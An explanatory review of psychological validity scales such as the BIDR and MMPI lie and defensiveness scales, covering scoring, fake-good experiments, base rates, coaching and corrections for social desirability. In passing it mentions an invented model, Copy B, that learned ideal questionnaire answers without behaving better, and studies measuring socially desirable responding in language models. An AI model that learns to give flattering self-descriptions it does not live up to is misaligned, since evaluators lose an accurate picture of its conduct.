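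In three studies of German students, continuous scores were more reliable than dichotomous scores. When 27 students tried to make a bad impression, their continuous impression management scores fell by 21 points on average, while their dichotomous scores hardly changed. A person who drops from 5 to 1 on an item loses four points under continuous scoring but none under dichotomous scoring, which gives no points for a 5. *Detecting Faking on Self-Report Measures Using the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2023) also tests a version that counts extreme denials of desirable conduct.

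It is still unclear whether dichotomous or continuous scoring of the BIDR is better. Noteborn, Hildebrand and colleagues, in *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2025), studied two Dutch samples, of 577 and 719 people, and found that dichotomous scoring generally gave better internal consistency and a better fit to their statistical models. Stöber and colleagues found that most researchers used continuous scoring, while Noteborn and colleagues report the opposite, so a BIDR score means little unless the researcher says how they calculated it.

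### Four difficult respondents

The impression management scale records what people claim about their conduct, but not why they claim it. The table illustrates the difficulty this causes, using four invented respondents with the scores one would expect given the wording of the items.

| Respondent | Impression management | Self-deceptive enhancement | Likely change if the test becomes anonymous |
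|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere saint, who really behaves as described | High | Average | Little |
| Confident self-deceiver, who overrates their own judgement | Average | High | Little |
| Job applicant who lies about their honesty | High | Average or high | Impression management falls |
| Person repeating a moral creed | High | Average | Little |

A person who truthfully reports never lying or breaking the law gets the same impression management score as an applicant who falsely reports it. Dichotomous scoring, which counts only extreme answers, does not help, because the truthful person gives extreme answers too. As with the L scale, a high score is good evidence of distortion only if people who behave this well are rare.

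Self-deceivers are the easiest to identify if their illusions are about their competence. But someone who sincerely and wrongly believes that they have never taken advantage of anyone will score higher on impression management, because that scale contains the items about honesty. An examiner who took the scale's name literally would then accuse them of lying deliberately.

As a child, the person repeating a creed learned that decent people always obey the law. They now give that answer without thinking about their own driving or trying to impress the examiner. Copy B, the invented model that learned ideal questionnaire answers without behaving better, resembles this person more than it resembles the applicant.

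Comparing anonymous with public answers would help identify the applicant, whose score depends on having an audience. To tell the saint from the person repeating a creed, the examiner would also need to know how each of them behaves.

### Agentic and communal content

People who sincerely overrate their own honesty expose a flaw in the design of the BIDR. Its two scales are supposed to differ in whether the respondent knows that an answer is exaggerated, but they also differ in subject matter. The self-deceptive enhancement items mostly concern confidence, rationality and control, which psychologists call agentic qualities. The impression management items mostly concern honesty and following rules, which are communal qualities, meaning those that make someone a good member of a group.

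In 1998 Paulhus and Oliver John distinguished an egoistic bias, in which people describe themselves as superheroes who are exceptionally able or brave, from a moralistic bias, in which they describe themselves as saints. Either kind of exaggeration may be sincere or deliberate. In the egoistic case, a surgeon may honestly overrate their skill, while an applicant for a sales job may knowingly claim never to feel nervous. In the moralistic case, a parent may sincerely believe that they have always been fair, while an applicant for a nursing job may pretend never to lose patience. According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, later versions of the lab's instruments cover all four combinations.

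The Bidimensional Impression Management Index (2014) applies this division to impression management alone, with one agentic and one communal scale. Both scales had adequate reliability whether people answered honestly or faked. When its developers varied the type of job, scores on the two scales changed differently. The agentic scale is meant to detect applicants who pretend to be fearless but admit to gossiping, who could pass the BIDR's impression management scale.

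Dividing the items by content does not reveal whether respondents believe their answers. In other experiments, both egoistic and moralistic scales correlated most strongly with outside signs of self-enhancement when people answered honestly. When people were under pressure to look good, the same scales correlated more strongly with outside signs of impression management. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the circumstances of the test as well as the wording of the items. Paulhus Lab acknowledges that nobody has yet found a way to separate style from content in these scales, and has turned to a technique that measures exaggerated claims of knowledge instead.

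### The 16-item short form

The BIDR's 40 items are a lot to add to another questionnaire, so researchers have produced at least eight short forms. Noteborn and colleagues found that only four items appear in seven or more of them, so scores from different short forms are not interchangeable.

Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding*, tested a Swedish version of a 16-item form, with eight items for each component and continuous scoring, on 1,887 people, including prison inmates, nurses and managers. The items again formed two groups, much the same in every type of respondent, and the two scores correlated at only .015. Internal consistency ranged from .70 to .79 for self-deceptive enhancement and from .62 to .73 for impression management, which is modest for judging individuals. The most informative impression management item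 asked whether the respondent had ever taken advantage of someone, and the least informative was a claim never to hide mistakes.

People with high self-deceptive enhancement scores described themselves as less neurotic, more extraverted and more conscientious, while those with high impression management scores described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and honest. Dåderman and colleagues take these stable patterns as evidence that the scales measure real ways of regulating oneself and not just distortion. However, the personality scores were also self-reported, so respondents who exaggerated on both questionnaires would strengthen the correlations. The inmates also answered anonymously and without consequences, which makes the study a weak test of how the scales work when respondents have something at stake.

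The short form also lacks the balance between agree-keyed and disagree-keyed items that Paulhus designed into the original. Agreement raises the score on all eight self-deceptive enhancement items but lowers it on six of the eight impression management items. A respondent who fully agrees with every statement gets the maximum of 56 for self-deceptive enhancement and only 20 for impression management. A general tendency to agree therefore pushes the two scores in opposite directions and could hide a positive relationship between them. The agreement bias of many language models would have the same effect.

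The BIDR is not always reliable when given to new populations. *Validating the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Reporting in a low literacy adolescent population in Burkina Faso* found a correlation of just .06 between two rounds of testing, so a teenager's first score barely predicted the second. The researchers suspect problems with translation, content that did not suit local life, or the reverse-scored items, though they could not rule out that the concept itself does not apply everywhere.

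## Human experiments in which people are told to look good

Psychologists usually test a validity scale by telling some respondents to answer as they really are (the standard instruction) and others to make the best possible impression (the fake-good instruction). Because experimenters assign the instructions, they know who is faking and can check whether the scale identifies them. Clinics and employers almost never know which of their respondents are faking.

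### Two versions of the experiment

In some experiments, researchers randomly assign people either to answer honestly or to make themselves look good. With enough people, the two groups should be similarly virtuous, so any large difference in scores must come from the instruction. In other experiments, the same people take the test twice, once under each instruction. Comparing each person's two scores cancels out their usual level of virtue, which makes small changes easier to see.

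In *Detecting Coached Underreporting on the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF* (Bolinger, 2009), psychology undergraduates answered normally and then faked a week later, so they already knew the items when they faked. Having half the students fake first would have separated the effect of faking from the effect of repeating the test.

The two versions can also produce very different effect sizes from the same change. If honest scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, dividing a six-point rise by it gives an effect size of 1.0. But if everyone's score rises by a similar amount, the standard deviation of the changes might be only 2 points, and dividing by that gives 3.0. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses the second calculation when running this experiment on language models, so its figures are not directly comparable with most of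 the human ones.

### How well the scales separate fakers from honest respondents

Ruth Baer and Joshua Miller published a meta-analysis of the MMPI-2 experiments in 2002. People told to underreport differed from people given the standard instruction by an average of 1.25 standard deviations on the test's underreporting measures, according to the summary in *Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts* (Gonzalez, Novo and Farrajota, 2022).

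That is a large effect for psychology, but the groups still overlap a lot. To classify individuals, an examiner must choose a cutoff and flag everyone at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of fakers the cutoff flags, and specificity is the share of honest people it does not flag. The table shows the sensitivity and specificity that a difference of 1.25 standard deviations would give if honest respondents averaged a T score of 50 and both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread.

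| Cutoff (T score) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 74% | 73% |
| 60 | 60% | 84% |
| 65 | 40% | 93% |
| 70 | 23% | 98% |
| 80 | 4% | 99.9% |

Real validity scales have skewed distributions, and some separate the groups better than others, so these figures are only a guide. They do show that a strict cutoff can miss most fakers. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* requires a T score of 80 on L-r to count underreporting as definite. On a scale with average separation, that cutoff would catch only about one faker in 25.

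The scales in later editions pass the same kind of test. In *Validity of the MMPI-2-RF (Restructured Form) L-r and K-r Scales* (2008), Sellbom and Bagby reanalysed three samples originally collected to study the MMPI-2 and found that the two shortened scales could also detect underreporting. For the MMPI-3, *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025) describes an experiment with 484 undergraduates and adults recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer honestly, overreport or underreport on both the MMPI-3 and the CAT-PD, a questionnaire about traits related to personality disorders. Each kind of faking raised scores on the validity scales meant to detect it by 1.04 to 4.87 standard deviations.

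Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a cutoff halfway between the groups would classify 70% of people correctly at the bottom of that range and 99% at the top. The highest values probably come from studies of overreporting. Honest people endorse very few bizarre symptoms, so a faker's score has plenty of room to rise. It has less room on scales that measure claims of virtue, because many honest people already claim some virtues.

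### How the share of fakers changes the meaning of a flag

Sensitivity is the share of fakers that a scale flags, and specificity is the share of honest people that it doesn't flag. An examiner with a flagged answer sheet needs to know how likely it is that this person was faking, which also depends on how common faking is in the group.

The Supernormality Scale, a 37-item research questionnaire for detecting underreporting, gives real figures to work with. Respondents score by endorsing statements such as a claim to have all their problems under control. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* reports a sensitivity of .28 and a specificity of .93 for scores above 21. If b is the share of fakers in the group, the probability that a flagged person is a faker is:

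(0.28 × b) / (0.28 × b + 0.07 × (1 − b))

The 0.07 is the share of honest people whom the scale wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people.

| Fakers in the group | Fakers flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is faking | Chance that an unflagged person is faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 14 | about 67 | 17% | 4% |
| 300 (30%) | 84 | 49 | 63% | 25% |
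| 800 (80%) | 224 | 14 | 94% | 76% |

In the first group, five out of six flags are false alarms. In the last group, nearly every flag is correct, but most of the people who pass are faking too. The middle group is the most realistic for high-stakes testing, since Baer and Miller estimated that about 30% of people underreport in settings such as job selection and custody evaluations. In that group, passing the scale lowers the chance that someone is faking from 30% to only 25%.

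A lower cutoff catches more fakers but also flags more honest people. Flagging everyone who scores above 14 raises sensitivity to .74 but cuts specificity to .42. In the group with 300 fakers, the scale would flag 222 of them and 406 honest people, so a flagged person would have a 35% chance of being a faker, hardly more than someone picked at random. The scale performs this poorly despite good reliability, with an internal consistency of .86 and a correlation of .90 between two sittings.

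Examiners can also combine scales. Baer and Miller noted that flagging people for one high score produces more false alarms, while requiring several high scores misses more fakers. Gonzalez and colleagues think the choice should depend on how serious each mistake would be. An employer with hundreds of applicants for a few jobs may accept losing some honest ones, but a court deciding about one person should be much more reluctant to label them an underreporter.

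### What coaching does to detection

Test-takers who know about the validity scales are harder to detect when they underreport symptoms. Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995), in *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, offered college students incentives to underreport on the MMPI-2. One group learned nothing about the validity scales, another got general information about them and a third got detailed information. The underreporting scales distinguished the uninformed students from a control group that answered normally. They were much less effective at detecting the two informed groups, so general information was apparently enough to help students avoid detection.

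The result is unsurprising for a scale such as L, because even some uncoached respondents can tell what its items are for. The Wiggins Social Desirability scale held up better than the others.

Adults in psychotherapy make a better test than students, most of whom have few symptoms to hide. In a similar experiment, researchers told some outpatients to underreport their symptoms, briefly warned half of them that the test contained scales for detecting an unrealistically good impression, and compared both groups with patients and members of the public who answered normally. The comparison with the public matters most in practice, since an examiner usually has to distinguish a patient who is hiding symptoms from someone who has none. The scales did this reasonably well when the patients had not been warned and somewhat less accurately when they had.

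Bolinger's results are more favourable to the scales. Even after coaching, students scored differently on L, K, L-r and K-r than they had when answering honestly a week earlier. But a scale can show a reliable difference in averages and still classify individuals poorly. If coached answers averaged half a standard deviation above honest ones, a few dozen students would be enough to detect the difference, yet the best single cutoff would still misclassify about 40% of the answer sheets. Bolinger's finding is therefore compatible with the fall in accuracy that Berry and colleagues observed.

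*You Can't Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2*, Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis of studies with the English-language test, reports that knowing how the test detects exaggeration also helps people who exaggerate symptoms evade its scales.

If coaching halved the average separation of 1.25 standard deviations between fakers and honest people, sensitivity at a cutoff of 65 would fall from 40% to about 19%. Specificity would stay at 93%.

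### Making trait scores harder to fake

Personality questionnaires are at least as easy to fake as clinical ones, because most items have an obviously better answer. On the Big Five, Okada and colleagues treat higher agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower neuroticism, as desirable. A respondent who wants to impress can shift all five scores in these directions by giving every flattering statement the top rating.

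A test designer can try to prevent faking, rather than detect it afterwards, by using forced choice, in which respondents compare statements instead of rating each one. A pair might contrast "Take time out for others" with "Get chores done right away". Both describe something good, so a respondent who wants to look perfect generally gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The format protects against faking only if the paired statements are similarly desirable, which they would not be if the alternative were "Insult people".

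Okada and colleagues cite three meta-analyses (Cao and Drasgow, 2019; Martínez and Salgado, 2021; Speer and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that forced choice reduces faking in people compared with ordinary rating scales, particularly when the stakes are high. It does not prevent faking altogether, because two statements that are equally admirable in general may not be equally admirable for a particular job. An applicant for a nursing post, for example, can reasonably guess that the statement about helping others is the better choice.

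Forced choice also has a drawback in how it is scored. A test might have 20 pairs that each contrast an agreeable statement with a conscientious one, and award a point to whichever trait the respondent chooses. Suppose Nina is extremely agreeable and very conscientious, while Omar is rather disagreeable and even less conscientious. Both find the agreeable statement more accurate in 14 pairs, so both score 14 for agreeableness and 6 for conscientiousness. Because every respondent's points add up to 20, the scores don't show that Nina has much more of both traits. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, are no use for comparing one person with another.

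Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a person's traits from the whole pattern of answers, can recover some of the lost information. In the version that Okada and colleagues use, each statement has a strength equal to a × θ, where θ is the respondent's level of the trait and a is how closely the statement reflects it. The respondent's preference depends on the difference between the two strengths:

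a₁ × θ₁ − a₂ × θ₂

If a₁ and a₂ are both 1, raising both traits by one unit leaves the difference unchanged, so the answer gives no information about the respondent's overall level. If a₁ is 1.5 and a₂ is 1, the same rise increases the difference by 0.5. Many such pairs together give some information about the overall level, though less than ratings would.

People who claim every virtue at once inflate the overall level of their trait scores. A well-matched forced-choice test resists this kind of faking partly because it is less sensitive to that level, whether or not the respondent has inflated it. It is therefore better at showing which of a person's traits are strongest than whether the person is admirable overall.

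### From instructed faking to real stakes

Fake-good experiments show that a scale responds to an instruction to fake, but not that a high score under ordinary conditions means faking. If an experimenter gives students an agreeableness questionnaire and tells half of them to answer as the kindest person imaginable would, their scores will rise, but nobody would conclude that a high agreeableness score is a sign of dishonesty. In the MMPI-3 experiment, too, the instructions shifted the ordinary trait and symptom scales along with the validity scales. A validity scale must also be one on which honest people rarely score high, and whether it is can vary from one population to the next.

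The experimental groups also differ from their real counterparts. People told to fake have the experimenter's permission and little to lose if they are caught, so they may exaggerate more crudely than an applicant who needs to stay believable. This would make a scale look more accurate than it is. Some people in the honest group may also be holding back, which would make the scale look less accurate. Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that college students conceal mild psychotic experiences even when promised anonymity.

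One alternative is to compare groups with different reasons to fake. Gonzalez and colleagues did this with the MMPI-2 results of 339 community volunteers, 344 people undergoing recruitment or assessment by an organization, and 695 mental health outpatients. They had already excluded anyone with inconsistent answers or too many omissions. Underreporting, as the scales measured it, was most common in the organizational group. The three groups differed most clearly when the researchers required T scores of at least 65 on all three of the L, K and S scales. People who met this criterion scored consistently lower on the clinical scales.

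One would expect this if the applicants were hiding symptoms, but also if they were healthier. The organizational group was mostly men in their twenties, all of whom were working or studying. Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted their comparisons of average scores for age, sex and education, but they had no independent record of anyone's mental health or honesty, so they could not directly count how many honest people their criterion flagged.

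Good psychological adjustment is a less convincing explanation for high scores among parents in custody disputes. In one comparison, 223 parents in court-ordered custody evaluations scored higher on K and S than 100 parents from intact families. Parents in a court case are unlikely to be better adjusted than other parents, so at least part of the difference probably reflects their wish to keep their children.

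Testing the same people with and without something at stake removes the differences between groups. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* (2007) reports two studies, of 57 and 62 army officer trainees. The trainees took the BIDR's self-deceptive enhancement scale and a related scale for communal impression management when they applied to their training programme, and again three years later, when their places were secure. Scores were generally higher when they applied, as they should be if the scales detect an effort to impress. But trainees who scored higher than their peers as applicants mostly still did so three years later.

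The researchers concluded that each scale measures three things to some extent: adjustment to the occasion, a lasting habit of self-flattery, and real differences in personality. The fall in average scores is evidence for the first. Stable rankings are evidence for the other two but, as in Perinelli's Dutch surveys, cannot distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as reports from spouses. Three years of officer training may also have changed how the trainees behaved, which would make the fall in scores harder to interpret. Both samples consisted of people who had won a place, so the results provide no evidence about rejected applicants.

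Stable rankings create a practical problem for anyone who uses such a scale to screen applicants. Suppose applying for a job raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation. The share of people with a T score of 65 or more would rise from about 7% to 16%, although everyone had exaggerated by the same amount. An employer who rejected that 16% would mainly reject people who always describe themselves as unusually virtuous, and would pass an applicant who had inflated a low score to an average one.

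## Human studies that compare scale scores with spouses, behaviour and job performance

Researchers compare scores on social desirability scales with an external criterion, such as a spouse's opinion, a choice about real money or performance at work, to find out whether high scorers are really virtuous or only say they are. The same studies examine whether a validity scale can make a test's other scores more accurate, which is what most users want it to do.

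### The suppressor test

Suppose a self-report of agreeableness reflects partly real agreeableness and partly self-flattery, and a social desirability scale measures only the self-flattery. Adjusting the self-report for scores on the scale should then leave a purer measure of agreeableness that agrees better with a spouse's rating. Statisticians call a variable that improves a prediction in this way a suppressor, and Meehl and Hathaway applied the term to K in the title of their 1946 paper.

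Researchers usually remove the scale by regression. They calculate the self-report score that one would expect from each person's score on the desirability scale, then keep only the difference between the actual and the expected score. The correlation between these differences and the criterion is the semipartial correlation:

(r_SC − r_SD × r_DC) / √(1 − r_SD²)

Here r_SC is the correlation between the self-report and the criterion, r_SD is the correlation between the self-report and the desirability scale, and r_DC is the correlation between the desirability scale and the criterion. Suppose that the self-report correlates .50 with the spouse's rating and .40 with the desirability scale. If the scale measures only style, it should be unrelated to the spouse's rating, and the correction helps:

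(0.50 − 0.40 × 0) / √(1 − 0.16) = 0.50 / 0.917 = 0.55

If the scale correlates .30 with the spouse's rating, the correction does harm:

(0.50 − 0.40 × 0.30) / √(1 − 0.16) = 0.38 / 0.917 = 0.41

In the second case, people who claim many virtues on the scale are also rated as more agreeable by their spouses. Scale scores therefore partly reflect real agreeableness, which the correction removes. With these figures, even a weak correlation between the scale and the criterion, anything above about .10, is enough for the correction to reduce accuracy.

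A validity scale can be useful even if using it to correct scores doesn't help. A questionnaire might predict behaviour well among people who score low on the scale and badly among people who score high. The scale would then be a moderator, and an examiner could use it to decide whose answers to trust.

### Spouse ratings

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, ran the suppressor test on 215 adults aged 27 to 89. The participants and their spouses each described the participants' neuroticism, extraversion and openness. When McCrae and Costa corrected the self-reports with the Eysenck lie scale and the Marlowe–Crowne scale, most of the correlations with the spouses' ratings fell.

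The figures for neuroticism are the most informative. Self-reports correlated −.49 with the Marlowe–Crowne scale. If the scale measured only response style, correcting for it should have raised the agreement between partners from .58 to about .67, but agreement fell to .49. By the same formula, that drop implies a correlation of about −.31 between Marlowe–Crowne scores and spouses' ratings of neuroticism. People who claimed more virtues apparently seemed calmer to their spouses. McCrae and Costa concluded that the scales mostly measure real traits, and they questioned the widespread practice of correcting for lying or defensiveness.

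The results for the other two traits are weaker evidence. Extraversion correlated only .15 with the Marlowe–Crowne scale and openness −.13, so correcting for the scale could make little difference. Even if the scale measured only response style, correcting for a correlation of .15 would raise a correlation of .50 by less than .01. The participants were also anonymous volunteers with no reason to exaggerate, as McCrae and Costa acknowledged, so the study could not show how the correction works on job applicants.

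*Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) challenged the use of spouses' ratings as a criterion. McCrae and Costa had assumed that any flattery in these ratings was unrelated to flattery in participants' self-ratings. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues recruited 70 Icelandic couples who had lived together for at least a year. One partner in each couple described themselves, the other described the same person, and both answered the Marlowe–Crowne items about themselves.

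| Trait | Correlation between a person's Marlowe–Crowne score and their self-description | Correlation between the spouse's Marlowe–Crowne score and the spouse's description of the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −.38 | −.27 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .12 |
| Openness | .02 | .16 |
| Agreeableness | .48 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .33 |

Spouses who made flattering claims about themselves, such as never gossiping, also rated their partners as calmer, more agreeable and more conscientious. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues conclude that people flatter their spouses as well as themselves. If both partners do this, their descriptions become more alike, and correcting for the flattery could lower their agreement even if the Marlowe–Crowne scale measured only response style.

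This is a good objection to treating spouses as neutral judges, but it probably cannot explain all of McCrae and Costa's result. The correction can lower agreement only if the participant's own Marlowe–Crowne score predicts the spouse's rating. Flattery by spouses would produce this only if self-flatterers tend to live with other self-flatterers, and 70 couples were too few to test whether they do. If partners' scores correlated .30, multiplying by the −.27 in the table would give a correlation of only −.08 between a participant's score and the spouse's rating of neuroticism. The correction would then have raised the agreement in McCrae and Costa's sample to .62. To reach −.31 in this way, partners' scores would have to correlate above 1, which is impossible, although the −.27 is a rough estimate from fewer than 70 people. The spouses' ratings may also contain some truth, since considerate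 people may choose considerate partners.

McCrae, Stone and colleagues (1998), in *Identifying causes of disagreement between self-reports and spouse ratings of personality*, interviewed 47 couples about traits on which self-reports and spouse ratings differed substantially. They identified 16 reasons for the disagreements. For instance, partners had understood an item differently, had different periods or roles in mind, or one had feelings that the other could not see. Faking good was relatively unimportant. In an interview, people may hesitate to accuse a spouse of showing off, and these couples again had nothing at stake. Still, the study suggests that a perfect lie scale would remove only a small part of the disagreement between a self-report and an observer's rating.

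### Honesty and generosity

The BIDR's impression management scale consists largely of claims about honesty and obeying rules, so some psychologists suspect that it measures honesty. De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig (2014) tested this in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, using the HEXACO model of personality, which adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to a version of the Big Five. They collected descriptions of 1,106 students from the students themselves and from friends, relatives or partners who knew them well.

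Students' descriptions of themselves correlated with their acquaintances' descriptions of them at .45 for impression management and .34 for self-deceptive enhancement. Honesty-humility was by far the best predictor of impression management in both. If high scorers were mostly liars, their acquaintances should have noticed some of the lies. De Vries and colleagues therefore describe impression management as an expression of honesty-humility, which is nearly the opposite of what the scale's name suggests.

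However, Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott point out in *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (2021) that friends' reports can be biased, because people like their friends and want to present them well, and that outsiders judge honesty less accurately than some other traits. Recorded behaviour avoids both problems. They cite a 2015 study by Zettler and others in which people with high impression management scores behaved less dishonestly in experiments that gave them a chance to cheat, which fits the acquaintances' reports.

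Lanz and colleagues then carried out a much larger test, a meta-analysis of behaviour in economic games. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another person, who has no say. The meta-analysis covered six such games and 41 samples, with 8,980 participants who had also completed a social desirability scale. In 29 of the samples, the choices had real financial consequences.

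The average correlation between scale scores and generous or cooperative behaviour was .04, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .07. It was .07 when the choices were hypothetical and .02 when real money was involved. In the six samples where Lanz and colleagues could separate the BIDR's two components, the correlation was .07 for impression management and .03 for self-deceptive enhancement. The correlation did not clearly vary with the scale used or between online and laboratory settings.

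This is some evidence against the substance reading. Some of the scales include items that claim kindness directly, such as never hesitating to help in an emergency, and people who truthfully endorse those items should share more money than others. Trait scores predict specific behaviour weakly at best, but .04 is small even for a trait score.

The result also fits poorly with how testers use lie scales, since they treat a high score as a warning that someone's conduct may be worse than their answers suggest. Lanz and colleagues argue that if the scales measured such exaggeration, scores would have a clearly negative correlation with generous behaviour. The correlation was not negative, even when generosity cost real money.

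The prediction that high scorers give less depends on the assumption that selfish people praise themselves more because they have more to hide. If self-praise is instead a habit equally common among generous and selfish people, it should be unrelated to giving, which is the assumption behind the suppressor test for a pure style scale. The near-zero correlation is therefore strong evidence against treating a high score as a sign of selfishness, but weaker evidence against the idea that the scales measure a habit of self-praise.

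Lanz and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the scales mix style and substance and the two cancel out. A 2019 study by Müller and Moshagen, which they summarize, found signs of both in the same people. Participants played the dictator game once for imaginary money and once for real money. Impression management scores helped explain the gap between the two decisions, which would be expected if high scorers exaggerate their generosity when the money is imaginary. But high scorers also cheated less in a separate task. A 2016 meta-analysis by Connelly and Chang, which compared BIDR scores with self-reports and reports by acquaintances, also found a mixture, with more substance than style.

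Whichever explanation is right, correcting the self-report for desirability would barely change its correlation with giving. If a self-report correlates .20 with giving and .40 with the desirability scale, and the scale correlates .04 with giving, the semipartial correlation is (0.20 − 0.016) / 0.917, which is still .20.

### Why removing real flattery changes so little

Leising and three co-authors (2015) measured self-flattery without a desirability scale. They filmed 201 people doing 17 short tasks, such as telling a joke, singing a song and complaining to a noisy neighbour in a role-play. Each participant then watched their own recording and those of four strangers, and rated all five people on 46 adjectives. Four judges rated every participant on the same adjectives. A participant's bias was how much more favourably they rated themselves than would be expected from the judges' ratings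 of them and their own ratings of the strangers.

The participants also took three intelligence tests. Their self-rated intelligence depended as much on their bias as on their test results, with a standardized regression weight of .27 for each. But removing the bias raised the correlation between self-rated and tested intelligence only from .26 to .27.

The semipartial formula shows why removing the bias made little difference. The bias correlated .26 with self-rated intelligence, and dividing .26 by √(1 − 0.26²) gives .27. Removing a measure of pure style makes a large difference only when the measure correlates much more strongly with the self-report. At a correlation of .60, for example, removing it would raise an accuracy of .50 to .63. Leising cites simulations by Paunonen and LeBel (2012) that reached a similar conclusion.

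Even when a correction fails to make self-reports more accurate, the respondents may have flattered themselves. A clear fall in accuracy, like the one McCrae and Costa found for neuroticism, is more informative, because correcting with a scale that measures only response style should not cause one unless the criterion contains related flattery. Leising also notes that people with more to gain, such as job applicants, might flatter themselves enough for a correction to help.

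The same experiment included several questionnaires, so Leising could check which of them best reflected the participants' bias.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with self-flattering bias | Correlation with the judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BIDR impression management | .24 | .08 |
| BIDR self-deceptive enhancement | .34 | −.03 |
| SES-17 (a German social desirability scale) | .25 | .05 |
| Self-esteem | .36 | .27 |
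| Optimism | .34 | .37 |
| Depression | −.34 | −.24 |

The desirability scales did no better than ordinary questionnaires about self-esteem and optimism, which nobody uses as lie scales. But people with high self-esteem or optimism also made a better impression on the judges, while people with high desirability scores did not. So in this experiment the desirability scales reflected some flattery and almost no visible merit, much as the style reading predicts. However, the tasks gave participants little opportunity to cheat or be unkind, so they were a poor test of the honesty that the impression management items describe.

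### Job performance

For employers, the obvious criterion is job performance. In 1996 Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss published a series of meta-analyses whose title called social desirability a "red herring" in personnel selection. Social desirability scores did not predict job performance, and removing them from Big Five scores left the accuracy of those scores intact. Social desirability was related to emotional stability and conscientiousness, which they took to reflect real differences between people. Many researchers already thought McCrae and Costa had settled the matter, and these results gave them another reason to stop correcting scores.

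Critics replied that an average correlation can hide what happens among the top scorers, from whom employers hire. Suppose 100 people apply for five jobs, and honest test scores correlate .30 with performance. Five applicants of average ability exaggerate enough to score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation across all 100 falls only to about .26, but on average fewer than one of the 95 honest applicants would score that high, so the exaggerators get most of the jobs. Rosse, Stecher, Miller and Levin made this kind of argument in 1998 with data from real applicants, who distorted their answers more than current employees did and varied widely in how much they did so.

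The critics show that faking can matter, but not that a desirability scale can correct for it. In 1999 Ellingson, Sackett and Hough examined people who had taken a personality test both honestly and while faking. Correcting the faked scores for social desirability did not recover the honest ones. Such a correction lowers the score of an applicant who truthfully claims many virtues, and an applicant who inflates only the job-related answers may keep most of the gain.

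Validity scales may work better as moderators for some kinds of test than for others, because applicants can more easily distort their answers to a question about reliability when its purpose is obvious.

*‘Good Impression’ as a Moderator in Employment‐related Assessment* reports four studies of job performance that fit this expectation. A scale measuring the wish to make a good impression was a significant moderator in the two studies whose predictors were obviously related to the job.

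Job performance is also hard to measure. Many studies rely on ratings by supervisors, who may favour some employees or avoid harsh judgements. *The Occupational Performance Assessment–Response Distortion (OPerA-RD) Scale* describes a 20-item scale for detecting exaggerated or understated accounts of job performance, in both self-ratings and ratings by others. If supervisors reward people who present themselves well, their ratings share some of the favourable bias in the self-reports, and the suppressor test has the same weakness as it does with spouses.

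### The K correction

The K correction is a stricter version of the same idea, because it adds a fixed fraction of K to a clinical score instead of estimating from each new sample how much to remove. In a hypothetical example, psychasthenia scores correlate .50 with clinicians' ratings of anxiety and −.60 with K, and have the same spread as K scores. If K is unrelated to the ratings, adding all of K raises the psychasthenia score's correlation with them from .50 to .56. If people with high K scores really are calmer, and K correlates −.30 with the ratings, adding all of K lowers that correlation from .50 to .22. A regression-based correction would lower it only to .40.

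In 1989 McCrae, Costa and four other researchers cautioned against using the K correction in psychosomatic research, which studies links between psychological traits and physical health. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues list the 1989 paper among several in which correcting for social desirability failed to improve agreement with observers. This result is consistent with McKinley and colleagues' warning about using their K fractions outside the Minnesota hospital.

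### The dispute over applied assessment

The broadest challenge to validity scales came from McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance in applied assessment*. They looked for studies that tested whether a bias indicator, such as a validity scale, acted as a suppressor or moderator of another measure's accuracy. According to *Response bias* (2010), a forensic psychologist's account of the review, they screened about 4,000 candidates and found only 41 suitable studies across personality assessment, the workplace, emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic settings.

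McGrath and colleagues found enough studies in personality assessment and the workplace to conclude that support for bias indicators was weak in those two settings. A small set of studies suggested that random or careless answers do reduce accuracy. The other three settings had too little evidence to decide. Only one study, a 2006 investigation of defensive answers and misconduct in institutions, focused on a forensic population, and none tested the indicators in real custody or criminal proceedings.

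McGrath and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the weak results. The indicators might not measure bias well, distortion might be too rare or too common for them to help, or the criteria might be inadequate. They argued that psychologists should show that an indicator improves decisions about people before using it to make them, but they did not claim that people never distort their answers. *Response bias* adds that such indicators have screened out a disproportionate number of qualified applicants from minority groups, who scored higher on positive impression management.

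In 2011 Rohling, Larrabee and five colleagues published a comment that called the review by McGrath and colleagues misleading. They argued that its inclusion criteria were too narrow and excluded most of a large body of relevant research. They also accused McGrath's team of misinterpreting some of the studies it included and overlooking evidence of moderation. In their view, the wider literature supports the routine use of bias indicators in clinical work and research.

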